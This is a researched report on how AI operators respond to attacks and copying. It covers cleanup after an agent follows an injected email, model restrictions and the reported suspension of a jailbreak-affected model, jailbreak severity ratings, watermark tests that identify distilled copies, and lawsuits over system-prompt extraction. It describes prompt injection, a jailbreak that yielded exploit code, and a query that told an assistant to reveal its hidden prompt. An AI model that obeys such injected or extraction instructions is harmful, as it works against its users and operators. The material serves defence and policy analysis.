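### Cleaning up after an agent

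Improving the model protects future users from injected instructions, but it doesn't help a user whose agent has already followed them. No real employee lost a job because of the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration, but the letter shows what undoing such an action would involve.

The operator or user first has to stop the agent, end its logged-in sessions and replace any passwords or keys it could read, because an attacker who obtained a key could keep using it during the clean-up. The operator or user also has to remove the malicious email before restarting the agent, because the agent could read it again and send another letter.

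If the agent keeps notes between tasks, it may have saved the attacker's instructions there. Deleting only the conversation would leave them in place. Restoring the notes from before the attack would remove the instructions, along with anything useful the agent has saved since.

The user can then try to reverse what the agent did, which requires a complete record of its actions.

| What the agent did | Possible repair | What may remain |
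|---|---|---|
| Sent an email | Write to the recipient to correct it | The recipient has read it |
| Shared a document | Withdraw access and replace any passwords in it | Copies made in the meantime |
| Transferred money | Ask the bank to stop or return the payment | Money the recipient has already moved |
| Deleted a file | Restore it from a backup | Changes made since the last backup |

The operator should also look for other victims. An attacker who sent the email to one user may have sent it to thousands, and some of those users' agents may not have read it yet. Deleting or blocking the unread copies prevents further harm.

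OpenAI recommends that users keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need for a task, and check the details when it asks them to confirm an email or a purchase. Both precautions limit the damage a prompt injection can do.

### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Sometimes an operator learns of a weakness that it can't repair quickly. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe five kinds of restriction it can impose in the meantime:

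- It can block certain users or groups of users.
- It can limit how often people may use the model.
- It can remove abilities or functions, for example by filtering answers or reducing how much text the model can read at once.
- It can prohibit certain uses, such as high-stakes ones.
- It can shut the model down.

They adapt a four-stage process from cybersecurity. In the preparation stage, the company decides what would trigger a restriction, who may order it, and what customers can use instead. It then monitors the model and reports suspicious developments to the people in charge. If they decide to act, the company imposes the restriction and informs customers and authorities. Afterwards, it repairs the model, restores the service and reviews what went wrong.

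O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A company raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour, and people use the higher limit to run agents that destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the attackers and adding safeguards before lifting the limit again. The company has to draw up the approved list before the emergency so that the restored limit doesn't interrupt services such as ambulances.

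A company may hesitate to restrict a profitable model because it could lose money, damage its reputation or fall behind its competitors. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts allow for restrictions in advance. Their approach assumes that the company controls access to the model, but a company can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

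In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, a leading commercial model. Anthropic had released it on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either one, even inside the United States.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic doesn't report any malicious use of the jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter didn't detail its security concern, so this explanation of the order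 rests largely on the company's account.

The order covered only some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. With such a check, it could have blocked only the users the order covered. Other Claude models remained available, so customers could switch to an older one.

The shutdown took a few hours. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and Willison (2026), who was running a script that repeatedly called Fable 5, lost access at 9:59 pm. Restoring the model took much longer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

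In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the 99 per cent figure covers only that technique. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each jailbreak, which better indicates what happens once attackers adapt.

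Anthropic also says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to the older Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a group that tests coding models, saw Fable 5's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9 after the model's return. BridgeMind blamed the switches to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified its results, but they suggest some programmers may have lost much of the new model's benefit.

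The suspension probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. If so, an attacker could have used one of those models instead. However, Anthropic has an interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government may have feared that the technique would unlock more dangerous abilities than the report showed.

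### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
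- how many different attacks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can learn the technique

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools provide gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but it would now get CJS-0 because every security scanner can find the flaw.

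If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon researchers' jailbreak would probably also rank at or near the bottom of the company's severity scale. Anthropic drew up the scale after a jailbreak led to the suspension of its own model, so governments may want to check the scores themselves. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

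### Loosening a repair afterwards

A filter built in a hurry usually blocks too much, but the operator can narrow it later. Fable 5 originally blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the filter's rules over several weeks, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the filter. In the company's own tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Users should now get more help with everyday questions, such as what a blood test result means.

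Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally blocks harmful requests and professional research that could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful requests each version misses, so outsiders can't tell whether reducing false positives made the filter less secure.

A fall in false positives can also reflect a change in the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer false positives, partly because the company now lets users search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. This change helps programmers who want to check a company's software, but it also lets attackers run the same searches without a jailbreak.

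## Proving that a model was copied

An operator that repairs its system cannot take back the answers a rival has already collected. Account records can show that the rival collected them, but not what it did with them. If the rival trained a model on the answers, the operator may be able to show this by examining that model, and the evidence could give a court or a government grounds for a penalty.

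### How a watermark reaches the copy

A text watermark is a pattern of word choices that readers don't notice but someone with a secret key can detect. For example, iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026) describes a model writing "overcast" instead of "grey".

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model trained on watermarked text inherits a trace of the pattern. Their main method works like this:

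1. Before each new token, the operator's system combines the previous two tokens with the secret key and uses the result to pick a quarter of the vocabulary. These are the favoured tokens at that position.
2. The system raises the scores of the favoured tokens, so the model chooses them more often.
3. A distiller trains a copy on the text, and the copy picks up some of these preferences.
4. The operator sends the suspected copy prompts similar to those the distiller may have used.
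5. The operator uses the key to work out which tokens were favoured at each position, and counts how many of them the suspect chose.

The favoured tokens depend on the two tokens before them, so the copy learns which tokens to favour only for pairs that occurred in its training text. The operator therefore counts only tokens that follow pairs found in the operator's watermarked text.

### From a count to a p-value

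A model that never saw the watermarked text should choose favoured tokens about a quarter of the time. Let *N* be the number of tokens counted, *s* the number that were favoured, and γ the favoured share of the vocabulary. The p-value is the probability that such a model would choose at least *s* favoured tokens by chance:

*p* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) γ^*i* (1 − γ)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = *s* to *N*,

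where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tokens out of *N*. For large *N*, the operator can get nearly the same result from

*z* = (*s* − γ*N*) / √(*N*γ(1 − γ)),

which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above the expected number.

Suppose the operator counts 10,000 tokens. An innocent model should choose about 2,500 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 43. If the suspect chose 2,700, *z* is 4.6 and the p-value is about 2 in a million. If the operator counted only 1,000 tokens and the suspect chose the same share, 270, the p-value would be about 8 per cent, which is far too high to support an accusation.

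At a p-value threshold of 0.001, an operator who tests 1,000 innocent models can expect to accuse one of them. A p-value of 0.001 does not mean that the suspect has a 0.1 per cent chance of being innocent. An operator who tries 1,000 keys on one innocent model has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that seems to fit. To rule this out, the operator could deposit the key with a third party before the test.

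The calculation also assumes that the tokens are independent. If a prompt contains watermarked text, an innocent model may repeat phrases from it and appear to favour the tokens that the watermark favours. In the test that uses only a model's outputs, Sander and colleagues got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that weren't trained on watermarked text. When they excluded such repetitions, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

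### How much copied text the test needs

Sander and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 100,000 questions and answers written by another Llama model. With access to the copy's weights, they got a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. With only the copy's outputs, they needed 10 per cent of the text to be watermarked and about 10,000 queries.

If the operator had kept the answers it gave the distiller, 1 per cent was enough even without access to the weights. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the logs from a distiller's accounts after suspending them.

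Further training weakens the trace. After a second round of training on human-written text, the p-value in one test rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence.

The method works much less well if the favoured tokens depend on more of the preceding text, because longer sequences seldom recur. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such cases, WM-Basin, which doesn't need sequences to recur.

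WM-Basin uses a small separate model, the probe, to compare texts. The operator calculates how the probe's weights would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. It does the same for its own model's answers, watermarked once with the real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys. It then removes the changes that answers from unrelated models also produce, and measures how closely the suspect's remaining change matches each key's. The p-value is

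*p* = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000.

To an innocent model, the real key is no different from the decoys, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 copies, made by training 24 models on another model's maths answers. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, WM-Basin recognised 79 per cent of the copies when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29 per cent for the older test. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, WM-Basin recognised 45 per cent and the older test 1.3 per cent. WM-Basin mostly missed copies that had learned little maths.

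WM-Basin did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the training text was watermarked, but detected over 90 per cent of copies when at least 75 per cent was. The operator also has to test on the subjects the distiller asked about, which account logs can help identify. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, questions from the collection used for the copying exposed 83 per cent of the copies, but programming questions exposed only 4 per cent.

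Neither reinforcement learning nor compression that left a copy usable had much effect on WM-Basin. But after one kind of further training on clean text, WM-Basin did no better than chance, while the older test still flagged 39 per cent of copies at a 5 per cent false positive rate. A test that used both the weights and the copied answers flagged 92 per cent. A court that can order a company to hand over its model may therefore find evidence that an outsider can't.

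A negative watermark test doesn't prove that a model wasn't copied. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that distillers can remove inherited watermarks, sometimes while keeping what the copy has learned.

### Watermarks in commercial models

In August 2026, Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text to comply with the EU's rules on labelling AI-generated content. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), the marks apply worldwide for models launched in the EU after 2 August. Anthropic is also adding them to older models, though some of these may not mark text reliably under certain settings.

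Anthropic says the watermark can't be traced to a person, an organisation or a conversation. If a copy inherited the watermark, it would identify Claude as the source, but not whoever collected the text. Neither Sander's nor Chang's group tested Claude's watermark, so their results don't show how strongly a copy would inherit it.

### Fingerprints designed for distillation

An ordinary watermark raises the scores of all favoured tokens equally, including many that a copy would hardly ever use. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the changes on tokens a copy is likely to learn. It adapts antidistillation sampling, described earlier, to mark a copy instead of making it worse.

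The adjustment to the score of token *t* is proportional to

Δ(*t*) = *q*(*t*) × (*F*(*t*) − *L*).

*q*(*t*) is the probability that the operator's small proxy model assigns to token *t*, *F*(*t*) is 1 for a favoured token and 0 for any other, and *L* is the total probability of all favoured tokens. If *L* is 0.5, a favoured token with a probability of 0.3 gets an adjustment of 0.15, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.0005.

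In a test with school maths problems, the fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary watermark that reduced the accuracy of the operator's model by the same amount. Even so, one in 100 models that were not copied would also reach 0.01. A stronger fingerprint lowers the p-value but makes the operator's model less accurate. In a test of mixed training data, Xu and colleagues used a setting at which that model solved only 52 per cent of the problems.

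An operator could limit the damage by fingerprinting only the answers it sends to suspected distillers. But the distiller's training data would probably still include some unmarked answers, and the fingerprint became harder to detect as their share grew.

To avoid false accusations, Xu and colleagues use a conservative formula, *p* = exp(−2*N*(*g* − γ)²), where *g* is the share of favoured tokens. For the earlier example of 2,700 favoured tokens out of 10,000, it gives a *p* of about 3 in 10,000 instead of 2 in a million.

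### Tests that need no watermark

Dataset inference tests whether a model behaves differently on a particular set of training data than on similar data it has never seen. Researchers first used it on classifiers, which tend to place pictures they were trained on further from the border between two classes than new pictures. If a suspected copy does this with the owner's private training pictures, it probably derives from the owner's model or data.

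*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models. The researchers had in mind writers whose books a company might have used without permission, but an operator could use the method on answers it gave to a suspected distiller. The operator would also need similar answers that it had never sent to anyone. If the suspect's model predicts the sent answers noticeably better than the unsent ones, it was probably trained on the sent answers.

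The test needs about 1,000 texts and the suspect model's loss on each one. A company might disclose those losses only to a court or another arbiter. On models whose training data was known, the test gave p-values below 0.1 for every collection they had been trained on, and above 0.5 when neither set had been used in training. However, a threshold of 0.1 would allow up to one false accusation in every ten tests of models that were not trained on the texts.

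The two sets must also be closely matched. Maini and colleagues found that an earlier test labelled Wikipedia text as training data, although the model had never seen it, because the text was older than the comparison text. An operator that updated its model between collecting the two sets of answers could make the same mistake.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. For each possible source model, the paper measures how much better the suspect predicts that source's answers than the earlier version did. The source with the largest improvement is the most likely to have been copied.

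This method picked the right source out of ten for all seven publicly released copies tested. But it needs the suspect model's output probabilities, and it failed when given only the source's final answers without its reasoning. It might also fail if the distiller saw only summaries of the source's reasoning, even though the operator has the reasoning itself.

It is also harder to decide whether any of the candidates is the source. Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 copies they had trained themselves, removing the true source from the list of candidates each time. When they had set the threshold using other copies of the same source, the method did not identify any of the remaining models as the source. When the source was new to the method, it wrongly identified another model in 5 of the 19 cases.

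| Test | Access to the suspect | Copied text needed | False accusations | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, Sander and colleagues | Outputs, or weights for a stronger test | 5 to 10% of training text, or 1% if the operator knows which answers were used | As low as the chosen threshold, if repetitions are excluded | Further training |
| WM-Basin, Chang and colleagues | Outputs | More than 10% of training text | 0.1% with 999 decoys | Mixed data and some further training |
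| Fingerprint, Xu and colleagues | Outputs or weights | No fixed minimum, but weak at small shares | No higher than the chosen threshold | Mixed data |
| Dataset inference, Maini and colleagues | Loss on each text | About 1,000 known texts | None in the tests | Poorly matched comparison texts |
| Earlier version, Rawat and colleagues | Output probabilities and an earlier version | 32 answers in one test | 0 or 5 of 19, depending on the threshold | Unusual prompts; the effect of rewriting is unknown |

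### Names, style and innocent explanations

A model that identifies itself as ChatGPT or Claude may have been trained on a rival's answers. But people post conversations with chatbots online, and a company that collects public web pages will pick some of them up. A distiller can also remove the names from the answers it copies. The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax tried to make Claude Code believe it was a MiniMax product.

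Similar style is somewhat better evidence. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared phrases were unreliable for identifying a model's source, but that copies tended to use the same grammatical patterns as the model they learned from. The method chose from a fixed list of candidates, so its best match would be wrong if the true source wasn't on the list. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) likewise claims only that comparing candidates can identify the source "to some extent".

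Unrelated models can share quirks. Rawat and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual characters more often than other models, and that this pattern carries over to copies of o1. Three Gemma models that they had chosen as examples of models that weren't copies showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

A model can also pick up a watermark through no fault of its developer. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that text quoting Claude could carry the mark. According to Axios, so could a press release that a person wrote and Claude only translated. Sander and colleagues mention another route, in which some of the people a company pays to write training examples secretly use a chatbot.

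A few watermarked web pages would probably make up too little of the training text to trigger these tests, but a public collection of a chatbot's answers could trigger them if a company used it for much of its training. A positive result is therefore good evidence that a model learned from the operator's text, but the operator needs other evidence to show that the company obtained the text improperly.

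### What public accusations have relied on

The main public accusations of 2026 relied on account and network records. In February, Anthropic cited IP addresses, metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and reports from other companies. In MiniMax's case, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. It didn't report a statistical test of any of the resulting models. OpenAI gave no technical evidence against Moonshot.

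In September, the US agencies went further and named the models they say the Chinese companies trained on American models' answers. For instance, the NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Their accounts of the DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns cite no statistical test of the copies. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

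Rawat and colleagues ran a statistical test on DeepSeek-R1 and found signs that it may have learned from o1 or from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. They call the work preliminary and say it can't support definite conclusions, partly because many current models have learned from one another.

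## Naming, suing and sanctioning attackers, and whether it deters them

An operator that knows who attacked it can publish the attacker's name, sue, or ask a government to impose a penalty. These steps come after the attack, so they protect the operator mainly by discouraging the attacker from attacking again and others from trying.

### When a penalty deters

An attacker who weighs costs against benefits will hold back if

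*i* × *r* × *L* > *G*.

Here *i* is the probability that someone identifies the attacker, *r* is the probability that they then receive a penalty, *L* is their loss from the penalty, and *G* is what the attack is worth to them after expenses. All four are the attacker's own estimates.

With made-up numbers, three kinds of attacker might compare like this:

| Attacker | *i* | *r* | *L* | Expected penalty | *G* |
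|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone jailbreaker | 0.2 | 0.9 | $50 | $9 | $20 |
| Criminal who resells stolen access | 0.2 | 0.1 | $1 million | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Foreign company that copies a model | 0.9 | 0.05 | $1 billion | $45 million | $200 million |

The penalty deters none of these attackers, but for different reasons. The lone jailbreaker risks little more than an account, which the operator can close without knowing who owns it, so *r* is high. Catching half of all jailbreakers instead of a fifth would raise the expected penalty to $22.50, just above the gain. That increase would not deter someone who wants instructions for a weapon, because they probably value the instructions far more than an account.

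Better detection alone wouldn't deter the reseller. Even if identification were certain, the expected penalty would be $100,000, no more than the gain, because the police in the reseller's country may do nothing. The foreign company is easy to identify but hard to punish. If *r* rose from 5 to 25 per cent, its expected penalty would be $225 million, enough to deter it.

The penalty also has to depend on what the attacker does. Suppose the company expects to be accused with probability *f* even if it never copies anything. Honest behaviour then carries an expected penalty too, and the condition becomes

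(*i* − *f*) × *r* × *L* > *G*.

If *f* is 0.7 and *r* is 25 per cent, the left side falls from $225 million to $50 million, and the company has no reason to stop. False accusations and penalties imposed for other reasons therefore weaken deterrence.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.AI, on the Entity List, which bars US firms from supplying listed organisations with controlled goods without a licence. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the reason was Zhipu's work for the Chinese military. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens of data from GPT-5.5. The threat of being put on the Entity List could hardly have deterred Zhipu, because it was already on the list.

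### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group collected customers' credentials exposed online, used them to get into accounts with AI services, and built tools to bypass the services' safeguards. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*, people used the scheme to make sexual images, including intimate pictures of celebrities without their consent.

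By 10 January 2025, a judge had allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the company described as instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft had not yet named any defendants. The seizure was closer to denial than to punishment because it took a tool away from the group without requiring Microsoft to identify its members.

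In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the people it was suing, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and left seven other defendants unnamed. It said the lawsuit was partly meant to deter others. Identifying the four doesn't ensure that they will be penalized. A US court order may be enforceable in the United Kingdom but is of little use in Iran.

The seized website is the clearest result of the suit so far. An earlier Microsoft case suggests how such suits can end. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York granted Microsoft a default judgment (one given when defendants don't respond) and a permanent injunction, at least in part, against two people who controlled networks of hijacked computers. The two were still anonymous when the case closed. An injunction can help a company take over an attacker's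 websites and servers, but the company can't collect damages from someone it hasn't identified.

### Suits over extracted prompts and answers

Legal claims against someone who only asked a model questions are less tested. OpenEvidence, which offers an AI assistant for doctors, has brought several. In February 2025 it sued a rival, Pathway Medical, for extracting its system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell the assistant how to behave. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get access.

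OpenEvidence later dropped that suit and moved its claims against Pathway into a second one, against the medical network Doximity. The defendants in the second suit admitted causing queries about the system prompt. According to the law firm Steptoe, one query asked whether a certain antibiotic belonged to a certain class and then told the assistant to give its prompt. (The lawyers call this prompt injection, but the user typed the instructions openly, so it is closer to a jailbreak.)

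The suits relied on several legal theories, and each has a weakness.

A trade-secret owner has to show that the information was secret and that the defendant obtained it by improper means. In OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway, the defendants replied that anyone could have asked the assistant the same questions. According to JD Supra, Pathway argued that this was lawful reverse engineering, like buying a product and taking it apart. The defendants also said OpenEvidence had alleged only an attempt to get the prompt. OpenEvidence withdrew its trade-secret and copyright claims before the court ruled on these questions.

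A ruling either way would change how companies behave. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) predicts that if courts treat such prompting as reverse engineering, new firms will enter the market with products built on their competitors' information. Operators might respond with stronger technical defences, which would also help them argue in court that the prompt was a secret.

**Computer misuse.** The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. According to Just Security, it fits distillation campaigns that rely on fraudulent accounts more directly than trade-secret law does. It fits less well when a customer with a valid account asks questions that the service will answer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to information on a computer doesn't break this law by getting it for a forbidden purpose.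 Terms of service that ban copying may therefore not be enough to make a paying customer's queries a crime.

OpenEvidence's contract claims survived a motion to dismiss, so the judge let them go ahead without deciding whether the company should win. The company made the same contract argument in a third suit, against Veracity-Health, which it accused of using over 600 carefully chosen questions to build a close imitation of its model. It also claimed false advertising and unfair competition in that suit, but did not mention trade secrets. Steptoe suggests this may be because users can see a model's answers but not its system prompt.

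A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A company that trains on such logs may never have accepted the operator's terms. The operator could still sue the seller if it can identify them.

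Steptoe recommends terms that explicitly forbid prompt injection, model extraction, reverse engineering and collecting answers in bulk. Terms this broad also put honest users at risk. For example, a security researcher who tests whether an assistant reveals its instructions would break them and have to trust the operator not to sue.

### What the US government has done

In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mainly Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. According to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026), the administration promised in the memo to share information about the attacks, help companies coordinate, develop best practices for dealing with distillation, and "explore a range of measures" to hold those responsible to account.

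The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with their host governments and sent Beijing a formal protest. Uren expected these steps to make some difference but not to stop the attacks, because AI is too valuable for Chinese companies to give up. He compared the steps with measures that had failed to stop two decades of intellectual-property theft.

The memo was also meant to make copying look less worthwhile. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes Kratsios as saying companies that build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. This is an attempt to lower *G* in the inequality instead of raising the penalty. But a company that tests its own models is unlikely to take a rival government's word for how good they are.

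In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Their advisory recommends defences but imposes no penalty.

Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models. The government would then have to consider them for the Entity List and for sanctions under emergency economic powers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November. A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which two representatives introduced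 in October, would have a federal agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. If companies expect diplomacy to come first, they will assign *r* a low value even when the evidence against them is strong.

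The measures that did take effect were mostly about something other than copying:

| Date | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Zhipu goes on the Entity List | Work for the Chinese military |
| October 2026 | Federal civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products | User data could reach the Chinese government |
| November 2026 | Overseas data centres need a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies | Access to restricted chips |
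| November 2026 | Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six others go on the Entity List | Suspected diversion of chips to China |

The order against DeepSeek also covers tools built on its openly available models, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). A US software company that used a free DeepSeek model in good faith would have to remove it before selling to a federal agency.

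The rule on overseas computing, which took effect on 19 November, could hurt much more. It applies to arrangements larger than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times and based on unnamed sources. One source said Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could take a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing. This suggests the US can impose a large *L*. But the rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they copy, so it gives them no reason to stop copying.

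The Commerce Department reviews licence requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), so it could change that by telling companies that their chances of approval depend on whether they stop copying. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including language for a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them. Under a permanent ban, the department could no longer offer access to those chips in return for better behaviour.

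### A proposal for penalties in stages

Just Security argues for penalties that increase step by step, each with clear conditions for lifting it, such as a verifiable promise to end the campaigns and dismantle the fake accounts.

1. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. This requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company acts against US security or foreign-policy interests, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.
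2. The president would then declare a national emergency over the copying. That would let the government bar US cloud companies from renting the three firms computing power for training, and freeze the US assets of individual managers, engineers and proxy operators.
3. If the copying continued, the government would block the companies entirely and threaten foreign firms that helped them.

The first step has obvious gaps. Blacklisted Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks and continued operating through them. They have also rented chips abroad or carried their training data to foreign data centres. The later steps would close some of these gaps but disrupt businesses that use Chinese models. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the US can't easily replace.

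Another option is criminal charges, and the House committee on China has recommended referring cases to the Justice Department. Just Security points out that an indictment is hard to enforce against someone in China, but suspects can be arrested when they travel. Uren mentions Xu Zewei, a Chinese man whom the US accuses of taking part in a 2021 hacking campaign. Italian police arrested him on holiday in Milan, and Italy extradited him to the US. An engineer who hopes to travel or work abroad may take that risk seriously even if the employer doesn't.

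### Sharing information between companies

A distiller can hide how many requests it sends by spreading them across several companies. If it splits 300,000 requests a day evenly among three AI companies and two cloud platforms, each of the five sees a customer sending 60,000, which could be an ordinary business. They can see that the traffic belongs together only by comparing records. Comparing records raises *i*, and it can also lower *G* if a distiller banned by one company can no longer move to the next.

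By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect adversarial distillation, according to The Straits Times. Huizenga's bill and the House committee's report both encourage an information-sharing centre that the government would help run. The three agencies want cloud platforms and resellers to take part too, because some resellers automatically obscure who their users are.

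The agencies also list signs to look for, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance or a subscription that carries as much traffic as a large company would. These signs are easy to share because they don't name anyone, but they are less useful than payment cards and addresses for identifying a particular attacker.

The effect of this sharing is uncertain. One of Reuters' sources said that when it became harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta. If so, Google's participation didn't stop Moonshot from using Google's models.

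### Denials and the charge of hypocrisy

China and the accused companies dispute the accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", and China has threatened countermeasures if the US uses them as a pretext to hold back China's AI industry. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to the architecture. A model can benefit from both new architecture and copied training data, so evidence of one wouldn't rule out the other.

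Mistakes in the accusations make denials easier to believe. Besides misdating GPT-5, the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, although it didn't come out until that September. They also say that DeepSeek trained R1, among other models, on the copied data, but they date R1 to early 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1, or given the wrong end date for the campaign. Neither mistake shows that DeepSeek didn't copy anything, but many such mistakes would make it harder to persuade other countries to support penalties.

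Another objection is that distillation is ordinary practice. The agencies call it a legitimate and useful technique, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that AI companies commonly distil each other's systems as part of legitimate work. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own.

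Many people also see hypocrisy in the complaint. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* notes that Anthropic trained Claude on copyrighted books. A court ruled that the training was fair use, but the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated some of the books.

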